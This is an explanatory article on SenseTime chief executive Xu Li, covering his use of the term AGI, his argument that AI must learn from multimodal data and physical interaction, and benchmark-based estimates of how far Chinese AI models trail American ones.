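# Xu Li on the Path to AGI in China and the Gap with the United States

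## Who is Xu Li, and what does he mean by AGI?

Xu Li (徐立) is a Chinese computer scientist who co-founded SenseTime, an artificial intelligence company listed in Hong Kong, and is its chairman and chief executive. SenseTime became known for software that recognises faces and other things in images. Since 2023 it has also built large models, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots and image generators. The company describes this newer work as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in English usually means AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. Xu gives his main speech of the year each July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In 2025 he spoke there at length about how AI becomes more general, without using the term AGI.

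### From face recognition to large models

Xu was a researcher before he went into business. According to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance*, he earned his first two degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2010, working on computer vision (getting computers to interpret images) and computational imaging. He stayed in Hong Kong as a postdoctoral fellow until 2013, then spent about a year and a half as a research scientist at the computer maker Lenovo. His speaker profile for the CogX conference, *Xu Li*, lists more than 40 papers in vision and graphics, as well as time at Microsoft Research, Adobe and Omron.

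SenseTime grew out of a laboratory at the same Hong Kong university. According to CUHK, Tang Xiao'ou, a professor there, set up the Multimedia Laboratory in 2001 and founded the company with his team in 2014. Accounts of Xu's role differ. Perez, in *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong's first hi-tech unicorn that no one's heard of*, relays Xu's recollection that in 2014 he saw a strong case for starting a business with long-standing academic colleagues. In Fortune's short 2018 profile, *Xu Li*, the academics start the company and then bring Xu in "to commercialize the idea". The dates in the company biography fit Fortune's version slightly better, since Xu remained at Lenovo until March 2015 and joined SenseTime's board that December. Either way, his job for more than a decade has been to turn a research group's work into products, which is relevant to his views on where research is heading.

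SenseTime's early products were vision systems. By 2018 the company had more than 700 corporate clients, Fortune reported, and it also supplied surveillance technology, with the Chinese government as a big customer. At the time, engineers trained a separate model for each job on hand-labelled images. In his 2025 WAIC speech, *A Decade of AI Evolution*, Xu recalled that the company's SenseFoundry platform had held more than 10,000 such models. The business continues, and in a New Year's Eve speech that SenseTime published, Xu said that half of China's roughly 300 prefecture-level cities (the tier below the province) run the company's urban algorithms.

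SenseTime's surveillance work also brought US restrictions. On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so anyone supplying it with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. For most items, officials refuse the licence by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), implicated SenseTime and seven other companies in repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. On 10 December 2021 the Treasury named SenseTime Group Limited a Chinese military-industrial complex company, which bars Americans from buying or selling its publicly traded securities but does not freeze its assets. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* cited as grounds a wholly owned subsidiary's face-recognition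 programs, which could determine a person's ethnicity and focused particularly on Uyghurs.

The Treasury acted as SenseTime was preparing a US$768 million share offering in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses*. The shares began trading on 30 December. A few weeks before, Xu had discussed the company's earlier placement on the Entity List in a Bloomberg Technology interview, *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021). He said the list "has no basis" but conceded that it had hurt the company's plans abroad. In January 2025 the Pentagon added SenseTime to a third list, of Chinese military companies. The law firm Crowell's briefing *New Year, Updated List* describes that list as primarily a "name and shame" exercise with some secondary effects.

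SenseTime made its move into large models public in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when it launched SenseNova at an event called Tech Day. SenseNova is a family of models whose Chinese name, 日日新, means "renewed daily". A company text published by MediaBUZZ describes SenseChat, a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and separate tools for generating images, digital humans and 3D scenes. All of them ran on SenseCore, the company's own computing infrastructure, which then had 27,000 graphics processors.

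Tang died that December, and SenseTime's shares fell by the most in more than a year, according to *China 'AI dragon' SenseTime plunges* (Chan and Cheng, 2023). Xu was already both chairman and chief executive. Under him, the company first developed language and vision models separately, then merged them into one series with SenseNova 6.0 in 2025, according to SenseTime's *Why We Are Firmly Committed to Multimodal General Intelligence*. "Multimodal" means handling several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. SenseNova U1 Pro, the flagship that SenseTime released at WAIC 2026, goes further by combining understanding, generation and action in one architecture, the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *AI moves beyond chatbots into real-world applications at WAIC* (2026).

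### Colleagues who are easy to mistake for him

Several of SenseTime's founders talk about AGI and competition with the United States, and English-language reports can make them hard to tell apart. Some sources reverse Xu Li's name to "Li Xu", and news style shortens two founders' names to "Xu".

The other is Xu Bing (徐冰). He sat on the board until June 2025, when he stepped down to lead the company's AI chip business, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *SenseTime Co-Founder Xu Bing to Step Down from Board*. He now chairs Sunrise, a chip designer that SenseTime spun off at the end of 2024. On a panel in Macau in May 2024, which Geopolitechs (2024) summarised in *Chinese AI entrepreneurs in conversation*, he estimated that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. He also said that in "the AGI era, computing autonomy is as vital as oxygen". In July 2025,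 zhangxinyue attributed this remark only to "Xu", after naming Xu Bing in the previous sentence, so someone who reads it out of context could easily credit it to Xu Li. Xu Bing has a direct interest in computing autonomy, since he sells the chips that would provide it.

Lin Dahua (林達華) is a co-founder and the chief scientist, responsible for research on large models and the infrastructure to train them. He also teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. At WAIC 2025 he told reporters that multimodality is the necessary path to AGI, which is the firmest statement on the subject from anyone at the company. GMT8 Press used the claim in the headline of its *Interview with Lin Dahua, co-founder of SenseTime* (2025). Wang Xiaogang (王曉剛), another co-founder, is chief technology officer. He oversees the research team and often speaks for the company on robotics. The three men's views overlap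 with Xu Li's, but a statement by one of them is weak evidence of how Xu Li would put the point.

### The speeches

Xu Li has set out his views on large models mainly in launch remarks and conference speeches. Besides the four occasions below, he spoke at Tech Day in April 2024, at WAIC that July and at the April 2025 launch of SenseNova V6, the series that merged the company's language and vision models.

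| Date | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | SenseNova launch, Tech Day | Growing models, growing data and the computing power they demand |
| July 2025 | WAIC 2025 | Where machine intelligence comes from, and learning from the physical world |
| 31 December 2025 | New Year's Eve broadcast, CCTV Finance | AI as a companion, and AI in education |
| 17 July 2026 | WAIC 2026 | Cheap AI for everyone, which strengthens people's abilities instead of replacing them |

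Most of this is company material. SenseTime supplied the text of the 2023 remarks and published the English versions of the WAIC 2025 and New Year's Eve speeches. The 2023 remarks accompanied a product launch, and Xu began the WAIC 2025 speech with the origins of intelligence and ended it by launching KaiWu, a model that generates driving video. *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (China Daily, 2025) reports that he also presented a platform for robots at a side forum of the conference, and said it would help robot makers achieve "real-world interaction". This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but when Xu names the missing ingredient in AI, SenseTime is often selling a product that it says supplies it. In the 2021 Bloomberg interview, the interviewer pressed him on losses, data law and sanctions, but the interview took place before the large-model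 period and does not touch on AGI.

Xu's emphasis also changed, from scale in 2023 to low cost by July 2026. He was then calling low cost the key to China's AI development, in remarks that the state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经, published as *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026). In the same speech, he said that ordinary people can now obtain skills that once belonged only to senior software engineers, as 东方财富网 reported in *AI真正走向大众不是替代人 而是放大每个人的能力* (2026).

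### One Chinese term, two meanings

English definitions of AGI typically require both breadth and a certain level of performance. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), an opinion article from a Shanghai news service, defines AGI as AI that can generalise between domains and reaches human-level performance across a broad range of capabilities. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, implies only breadth. *Tongyong* (通用) means "general" in the sense of "for general use", and the rest of the phrase means "artificial intelligence". A model that translates, writes code and describes photographs, but does all three worse than a competent professional, is therefore general-purpose AI but not AGI by Yicai's definition.

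Translators therefore have to choose between the two renderings. Either is possible, according to a note in the English version of Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology commissioned. The translation uses "general purpose" because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

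The word "usually" is important there because the article itself contains an exception. It reports an interview with Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing research institute devoted to 通用人工智能. Zhu sets three conditions for it. The system must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find for itself what needs doing, and act from values instead of being passively driven by data. These conditions require much more than broad usefulness. *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a brochure from his institute, 北京通用人工智能研究院, gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as the international academic name for its field. The translation therefore uses the weaker English term for something close to the stronger idea, so a general rule about Chinese usage can't settle what a particular speaker means.

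Xu Li's clearest direct use of the term "AGI" is in the SenseNova launch statement of April 2023. "In the era of AGI," he said, data, algorithms and computing power were "undergoing a new evolution", and he described SenseCore as infrastructure that the company had already built for that era. This makes most sense if AGI means general-purpose AI, because an era of models that could each do many jobs had plausibly begun by then, but an era of machines as capable as people across the board had not. This reading is uncertain because executives use "era" loosely at launches, and Xu also hoped to be "unlocking more possibilities for AGI", which could point to something still to come.

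His WAIC 2025 speech is better evidence. In SenseTime's English text, Xu talks about "general-purpose" and "more general" AI and contrasts it with the older vision systems, for which "We had to build dedicated models for each task." He is comparing one model per task with one model for many tasks, and he does not use human ability as a threshold. This fits the company's history. In 2021, before the SenseNova launch, SenseTime and its academic partners released INTERN, which they called a general vision model. According to CUHK, they wanted to overcome poor generalisation and the need for too much data. A translator may have influenced the English wording, but Xu contrasts specialised and general systems throughout his argument, so the contrast does not depend on a single word.

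The general-purpose sense therefore fits Xu Li's usage better, though this is less certain for his 2023 statement. In that statement and his two 2025 speeches, he doesn't define AGI, give a test for recognising it or predict when it will arrive. The closest he comes to a timeline in the WAIC 2025 speech is a projection that natural-language training data will run out by 2027 or 2028. His reticence is less unusual in China than it would be in the United States, where researchers and executives constantly argue about arrival dates. Geopolitechs observes in *What is AGI* that official public statements on AGI tend to be more cautious in China.

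## What does he say AGI requires?

Xu Li comes closest to listing requirements for AGI in his WAIC 2025 speech, which is mostly about data. He argued that machines learned first from images that people had labeled, then from text that people had written. Both supplies are limited, so he looks to interaction with the physical world for the next advance.

### Three sources of intelligence

Xu built the speech around the question "where does intelligence come from?" He said that better algorithms and faster chips matter, but less than the material a machine learns from, and he divided the history of AI into periods based on that material.

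The first source was human labelling, which SenseTime's early single-task vision models depended on. The second source, text, needs no labels because a web page already contains knowledge. Xu holds that knowledge is also denser in text than in images or video, and he attributes the breadth of today's language models to this density. The third source would be interaction, in which a machine acts, observes the result and learns from it. He said people learn this way from birth, before they have language.

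Xu also proposed a step between text and interaction: training models on pictures and words together. Images and videos on the internet hold knowledge that nobody has written down, and such models might extract some of it. He recommended multimodal models now, followed by world models, which predict or generate how a physical scene changes so that a machine can practise in it.

A year earlier, in SenseTime's *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局* (2024), which announced SenseNova 5.0, Xu instead emphasized the scaling law, which he said guided the company's work. The scaling law is the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. He also described a three-layer architecture of knowledge, reasoning and execution. The announcement does not define the layers, but their names suggest a progression from what a model has learned to what it can work out and then to what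 it can do.

The two positions are compatible. Data is one of the inputs to the scaling law, so a company that keeps adding chips but runs out of new text should expect each added chip to bring less improvement. SenseTime was already supplementing human writing in 2024, when it trained SenseNova 5.0 partly on a large amount of synthetic (machine-generated) data. In 2025, Xu began to treat data as the input in shortest supply.

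### Ten years of labels, 100,000 years of writing

Xu supported his history by comparing how long one person would take to produce two sets of training data. ImageNet, the image collection on which Geoffrey Hinton's team made its breakthrough in 2012, has about 14 million labelled images, and he estimated that one person would need 10 years to label them. He said GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person about 100,000 years to write. SenseTime's English transcript has "a thousandfold increase" here, but 100,000 divided by 10 is 10,000. This may be a translation error, since Chinese has a single word, 万, for ten thousand.

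Both time estimates are plausible. A person who labeled 14 million images in 10 working years of 2,000 hours each would spend about five seconds per image. Xu's writing estimate implies that one person produces roughly 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words, every day of the year. Few people write that fast, so 100,000 years is more likely too short than too long.

The amounts of data are less accurate. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives 300 billion training tokens, drawn from a collection of about 500 billion, so Xu's figure is two and a half times too high. He also overstated the number of images, because Hinton's team trained its winning network on a subset of ImageNet containing about 1.2 million. With both figures corrected, and at Xu's rates of work, the labelling takes about 10 months and the writing 40,000 years, which raises the ratio to more than 40,000.

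Despite his errors, Xu is therefore broadly right that language models had far more human effort to learn from. But years of effort are a poor measure of knowledge. A label may take five seconds and record only that a picture shows a dog, while the picture itself contains much more that a network can learn. Web text is also highly repetitive. The calculation helps explain why text produced broader models than labels did, but it can't show that interaction will produce broader models than text.

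Xu's forecast that text will run out by 2027 or 2028 agrees with the best-known published estimate. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI projected that developers would be training on datasets as large as the entire stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. After that, developers could no longer easily get more public text, but progress need not stop, because they can still reuse text, buy private archives or have models generate new material.

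Xu's co-founder Wang Xiaogang argues that text and images contain a finite amount of intelligence and that further gains have to come from the physical world, according to zhangxinyue (2026), in *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI*. Xu is more hopeful about what can still be gained from existing images and video.

### Training on pictures and words together

SenseTime favours native multimodal training, which means training one model on text and images together from the start. Xu called this approach "a natural path forward". Most multimodal models instead combine parts that developers trained separately. A visual encoder turns a picture into numbers, a small connecting module converts those numbers into a form that an already trained language model can process, and further training makes the parts work together.

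Lin Dahua, SenseTime's chief scientist, makes the fuller argument. According to SenseTime's summary of his article on multimodal intelligence, he holds that intelligence is fundamentally autonomous interaction with the outside world, and that language only describes that world. He accepts that adding vision to an existing language model costs less, but argues that a model built this way has difficulty learning how language and vision relate. He also sees a commercial case for multimodal models, because business reports contain charts, doctors combine records with scans, and cities and factories produce mostly video.

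In *对话商汤林达华* (高允毅, 2026), Lin pointed to a potted plant in his office and asked whether the interviewer could describe the exact position of every leaf. People take in such detail at a glance but can't put all of it into words, and Lin believes that an add-on encoder loses much of it too.

This argument is reasonable for perception but weaker for general intelligence, since plenty of intellectual work does not depend on visual details such as where the leaves are. SenseTime is a vision company, so it also benefits if vision proves essential. The same interview presents multimodal AI as a way for the company to use its strength in vision instead of competing with rivals on text and code.

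*From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes NEO, one of the native designs that SenseTime's researchers have published. NEO has no separate visual encoder. Two small layers convert each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and a single network then processes image and word tokens together. Each word can draw only on what came before it, as in an ordinary language model, but every part of an image can draw on every other part.

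NEO has a native architecture, but its developers started from Qwen3, an already trained language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They kept Qwen3's weights fixed while training the new parts to process images, and trained the whole network together only later. This matters for Lin's argument because a model that inherits its language ability from text-only training can't show that language and vision must develop side by side.

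Diao and colleagues also built a conventional model from the same Qwen3 and a separate encoder. At the larger of two sizes, NEO scored 54.6 to the conventional model's 54.1 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but only 60.9 to its 75.0 on questions about infographics. NEO used 345 million image-text pairs in its first training stage, compared with more than 6 billion for the conventional model. The results so far show that the native design can learn from much less visual data, which is an advantage, but not that it reaches a higher level of ability. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), a later paper from the same project, reports that NEO's successor still "largely narrows the gap" with conventional models.

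### Does learning from images improve reasoning in text?

Xu said in the speech that a SenseTime model's text reasoning also improved significantly after the company trained it on large volumes of image-text data and on multimodal reasoning chains (worked solutions that refer to pictures as well as words). He gave no figures, but if he is right, pictures could make up for part of the shortage of text.

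Researchers often see the opposite of what Xu claims. When SenseTime launched an earlier unified model, it said that many attempts at native multimodal training had weakened core language skills such as following instructions and reasoning. In its announcement of SenseNova V6, the series that preceded Xu's speech, SenseTime credited its advances in training on long multimodal reasoning chains. But the ranking it cited is for multimodal reasoning, so it doesn't test whether the benefit carries over to text.

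The best published numbers are in *SenseNova-U1* (2026), the technical report on the open models that SenseTime built on NEO. It compares them with two of Alibaba's models on text-only tests. Qwen3-VL is the more useful comparison because it starts from the same language model as the smaller U1 but uses a separate visual encoder.

| Text-only test | U1 (8B) | Qwen3-VL (8B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
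| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 81.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 87.6 | 88.8 | 91.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese-language exams) | 84.4 | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 49.7 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 91.1 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| IFBench (following complex instructions) | 67.0 | 29.9 | 64.5 |

U1 is far better than Qwen3-VL at following instructions, but the two are close on three of the four knowledge tests. The newer Qwen3.5 beats U1 on all four. These results show that a native model can remain good at text, but not that images made it better at text, because U1's developers also trained it on a great deal of text. Pure text made up 37% of the data in its pre-training stage, and later stages included code and written instructions. To test Xu's claim properly, researchers would need to give two copies of one language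 model the same amount of further training, with images included for only one of them.

Other research has found that skill carries over in the opposite direction, from text to images and sound. *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model that was trained to reason using only text and then scored 56.4 on MMMU, ahead of several similar-sized models trained on multimodal material. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model to reason using only text raised its average score on reasoning about sound and images by two points more than training on audio and video did. The text-only training also took less computing power, but it made the model worse at perception. Xu could still be right, since skills can carry over both ways. But if models can learn most of their reasoning from text and need images mainly for seeing, the case for vision as a source of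 general intelligence is weaker than he suggested.

### KaiWu and the problem of practice

Xu's third source of intelligence is difficult to use in practice because training a robot by trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Developers therefore let machines practise in simulators, but skills learned there often work less well in the real world, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Xu said SenseTime had repeatedly encountered this gap in its work on autonomous driving.

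His proposed remedy is KaiWu, the world model he launched in the speech. KaiWu takes a written description of a drive and generates the video that seven cameras on the car would record. The seven views must be consistent, so a passing van has to appear in the right place in each, and its number plate has to stay the same throughout. Users can change the weather, light, traffic and road layout. KaiWu can also alter real footage, for example by replacing a saloon car with a cargo van. SenseTime (2025) showed this when it launched Wu Neng, its platform for robots.

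Xu's main example was the "cut-in", when one car pushes into another's lane. The driver has to be bold enough to get in without risking a crash. Two self-driving cars can block each other when neither yields. Developers need many examples of cut-ins but can rarely film them safely, so a model that produces them on request would be valuable.

He openly showed how such models fail. In his examples, generated cars passed through each other at a junction, a white car drove over the top of a black one, and an elephant and a squirrel played on a see-saw. A driving system trained on such footage could learn that collisions are harmless. Xu said that KaiWu avoids these errors because it combines video generation with an understanding of three-dimensional space, but he supported this only with demonstrations. He reported no measurements of what matters most, whether cars trained with KaiWu's video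 drive better on real roads than cars trained without it.

The argument also has a gap. KaiWu's video is a model's prediction based on earlier recordings, not experience of the physical world, and it can be wrong about exactly the rare events those recordings lack. Xu treated it as an open question how far a small amount of real data can be turned into a larger amount of useful data. zhangxinyue reports that Wang Xiaogang sets a stricter standard for world models, which must not only produce realistic images but must also predict what happens when someone pushes an object or opens a door. Wang's own approach relies more on new recordings, made by people who wear cameras and force sensors while they cook, clean and handle objects.

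### What the kittens learned

Xu cited a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein to show that interaction matters. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit, round enclosure for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. A mechanism passed its movements on to the other, which rode in a small carriage and could not walk. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first controlled what it saw.

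Held and Hein then tested the animals on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep one on the other. The active kittens chose the shallow side, while the passive ones did not distinguish between the two. Xu told his audience that the active cat "learned much faster", but the experiment showed, more specifically, that the passive kittens had not learned to use sight to guide their own movements. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally on the cliff.

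Later research complicates the lesson. In 1970 Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, which supports the original explanation. But in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave kittens that could not walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens learned to judge depth. Perhaps the carried kittens of 1963 had paid less attention.

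At most, the experiment shows that an animal needs to move to learn visually guided movement. This is relevant to robots and cars. It suggests that KaiWu's most useful mode is the one in which the scene responds to steering, braking and acceleration, because a system that only watches finished clips is like the carried kitten. But the experiment did not test language, reasoning or any other ability that a general intelligence would have and a cat lacks.

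### Experience without a body

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), made an argument similar to Xu's at WAIC 2026. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) summarises his talk on "the era of experience" in one sentence. It reports that he said current language models depend on human data and don't explore for themselves, and that he called "real-world interaction feedback", in the committee's words, key to further progress.

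Experience in Sutton's sense doesn't have to be physical, so this doesn't clearly support Xu's third source. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton use the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that improved at mathematics without any physical interaction, by attempting proofs that a computer program then checked.

The distinction became much more important in 2026, when AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades and completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither required a robot. Mathematics and code suit AI because a computer can check the work, so a model can generate its own problems and attempts and learn from those that succeed. Xu's three stages do not include this source of new training material, which is neither human writing nor physical interaction. He came closest to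 including it when he said that models can already do some "recursive self-learning", but he did not treat this as a separate source.

Robotics still has the data shortage that Xu described. At WAIC 2026, a year after his speech, Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot said that the industry had far too little multimodal data about the physical world compared with what language models learn from (Chen, 2026, *China's robot firms' lament*). Wang Xiaogang told Chen that too few robots were working in real settings, where the data would come from. Companies need data to make robots useful, but they can't collect much of it until customers have a use for the robots. World models are one attempt to get around this problem, but Yao said that the lack of data was holding back their training too.

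How much this counts in Xu's favour depends on what AGI has to do. At the Wu Neng launch he described the combination of world models and embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot, vehicle or other machine) as "the next phase of AI development". If "general" includes driving a car and clearing a table, as his broad usage allows, an AI system will almost certainly need some data about the physical world, and few people would disagree. The disputed claim is that progress in intellectual work will also stall without such data once the text runs out. The mathematics and programming results of 2026 are strong evidence against that claim in fields where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence about law, management or scientific judgement, where no automatic check exists, but it is not obvious that driving video would help much there either.

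## How far behind the United States does he think China is?

Xu Li has not publicly said how many months or years China trails the United States in AI. He compares particular SenseTime models with particular American ones, usually on the day he launches them. He came closest to a national comparison at WAIC 2026, where he said that Chinese companies had gone especially far in cutting costs, 央视财经 reported. China could still trail in ability even if its models are cheaper.

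Some of his peers do give a number. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Beijing start-up 01.AI, told the Financial Times that the gap averaged about six months. He thought it had been as short as three months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its breakthrough model, and that it may later have grown to 12 months.

### Launch-day comparisons

When SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.0 on 23 April 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. The announcement varies in how strong a claim it makes. The Chinese headline uses 对标, which means measuring oneself against a rival, while the English headline uses "on Par with" and a heading further down uses "outperforms". SenseTime wrote that the model matched or beat GPT-4 Turbo in "mainstream objective assessments" but did not name them in the text. It named only image tests, reporting first place on MMBench, a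 broad test of image understanding, and high scores on six others.

That July, SenseTime said that its next version, SenseNova 5.5, was level with OpenAI's newer GPT-4o on several core measures.

In April 2025 Xu himself said that SenseNova V6 beat GPT-4o at fact-checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualisation, according to Cao in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models*. These are the four categories of a single test, TableBench, which consists of questions about tables. Xu also said that V6 Reasoner, a version that works through problems step by step, outperformed OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at multimodal reasoning. Cao doesn't name a test for this second claim. In July 2025 SenseTime compared SenseNova V6.5 with a newer rival, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

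The comparison from WAIC 2026 is less precise. The financial newspaper 证券时报 wrote in *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长* that SenseNova U1 Pro rivals OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 at producing complex pictures. It cited no benchmark, and the wording is its own rather than Xu's.

### The lag those comparisons imply

Each claim implies a rough lag, measured from the American model's release to SenseTime's. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, and SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.0 about five and a half months (169 days) later. If the two models were equal, SenseTime matched GPT-4 Turbo at most 169 days after its announcement. The figures below are calculated this way and are not Xu's estimates.

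| SenseTime model | American model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNova 5.0 (April 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 5.5 |
| SenseNova 5.5 (July 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| SenseNova V6 (April 2025) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 11 |
| SenseNova V6 Reasoner (April 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | 4 |
| SenseNova V6.5 (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 4 |

GPT-4o appears twice, with a lag of two months in one row and 11 in the other. The lags differ because SenseTime used different tests for the two launches, not because it fell nine months further behind. A company that picks both the rival and the test can arrive at almost any lag. The choice of release date also changes the result. Counting from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 makes the V6 Reasoner lag seven months instead of four.

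Xu compared V6 with GPT-4o, a model well below the best that American companies had to offer. Google had already released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro when he made the comparison, and OpenAI released o3 six days later. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o3 scores 146.8. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.8, only four points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

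### Independent measures

Epoch AI gives the most direct estimate for China as a whole. According to its index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Such a lag can double while Chinese models' scores stay flat, as scores from 2025 show. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July scored 145.3, just above Google's March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and just below OpenAI's o3 of April. That put it three or four months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored no higher. By then o3 was more than seven months old and none of the three had matched it. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's plausible ranges for Qwen3 and o3 overlap heavily.

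Most other measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. It is still informative, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch collects its own findings of this kind in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, pooled results from 17 benchmarks. The newest figure comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who counted the days that open-weight models needed to reach earlier frontier scores: Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

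| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
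| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from timing. Epoch's seven months is an average over several years, while Raschka's 93 days describes one unusually strong model soon after its release. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Nationality matters as well as openness. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

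The type of test makes as much difference. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and its questions can leak into the training data. Neither happens as easily with a private benchmark, which probably explains why the gap in the LessWrong analysis is about four months longer on private ones. The cybersecurity results also suggest that a general score can hide a longer lag in a particular skill.

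Newspapers sometimes report the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage can still represent several months. The open-weight models that Epoch found to be four months behind trailed by eight points on its index, which is about 5% of a score of 150. That percentage has little meaning, though, because the index has no natural zero.

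None of these measures includes the unreleased models that leading American companies use internally, so the gap between the best systems in each country is probably longer than these measures show. Outsiders can't test those models, and Chinese companies may be holding some back too, so it is hard to say how much longer the gap is.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, gave a related warning in January 2026. He said China's open releases had led some people to think it had overtaken the United States, when the gap might not have narrowed. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first months of 2026, which supports him, but AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shortened from the six to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

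The gap between released models in late 2026 is reasonably estimated at three to seven months, though it is longer on some private tests. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to up to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and American companies try to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

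### SenseTime's place among Chinese companies

The leading Chinese models on these measures come from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from SenseTime. So when Xu compares a SenseTime model with an American one, the lag his claim implies is a better measure of SenseTime's position than of China's.

On 8 February 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, SenseTime began offering DeepSeek's models on its own computing platform, according to 新民晚报 (2025). New business customers and developers could use 10 million tokens free over three months. This made commercial sense because SenseTime rents out computing power, but it would have had less reason to offer a rival's models if its own language model had been the best in China.

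Its best results are in sound and images. The same newspaper reports that SenseNova-5o, which holds spoken conversations about live video, ranked top in China in the first SuperCLUE-Live ranking, a Chinese-language test of such models, in January 2025. U1 Pro later ranked first in China and sixth in the world on Design Arena, a site that ranks AI-made designs, according to DoNews' *不止于追赶 SOTA，商汤想寻找 AI 的下一种可能*, a column favourable to the company. Five foreign models therefore ranked above it, so the claim that it rivals leading American image models holds only if "rivals" is read generously.

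Multimodal reasoning is a harder case for SenseTime because its strategy depends on multimodal models. In April 2025, the company called V6 China's leading model in that field. Six months later, the University of Hong Kong's business school published tests of 37 American and Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT series led in multimodal reasoning, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the strongest Chinese model.

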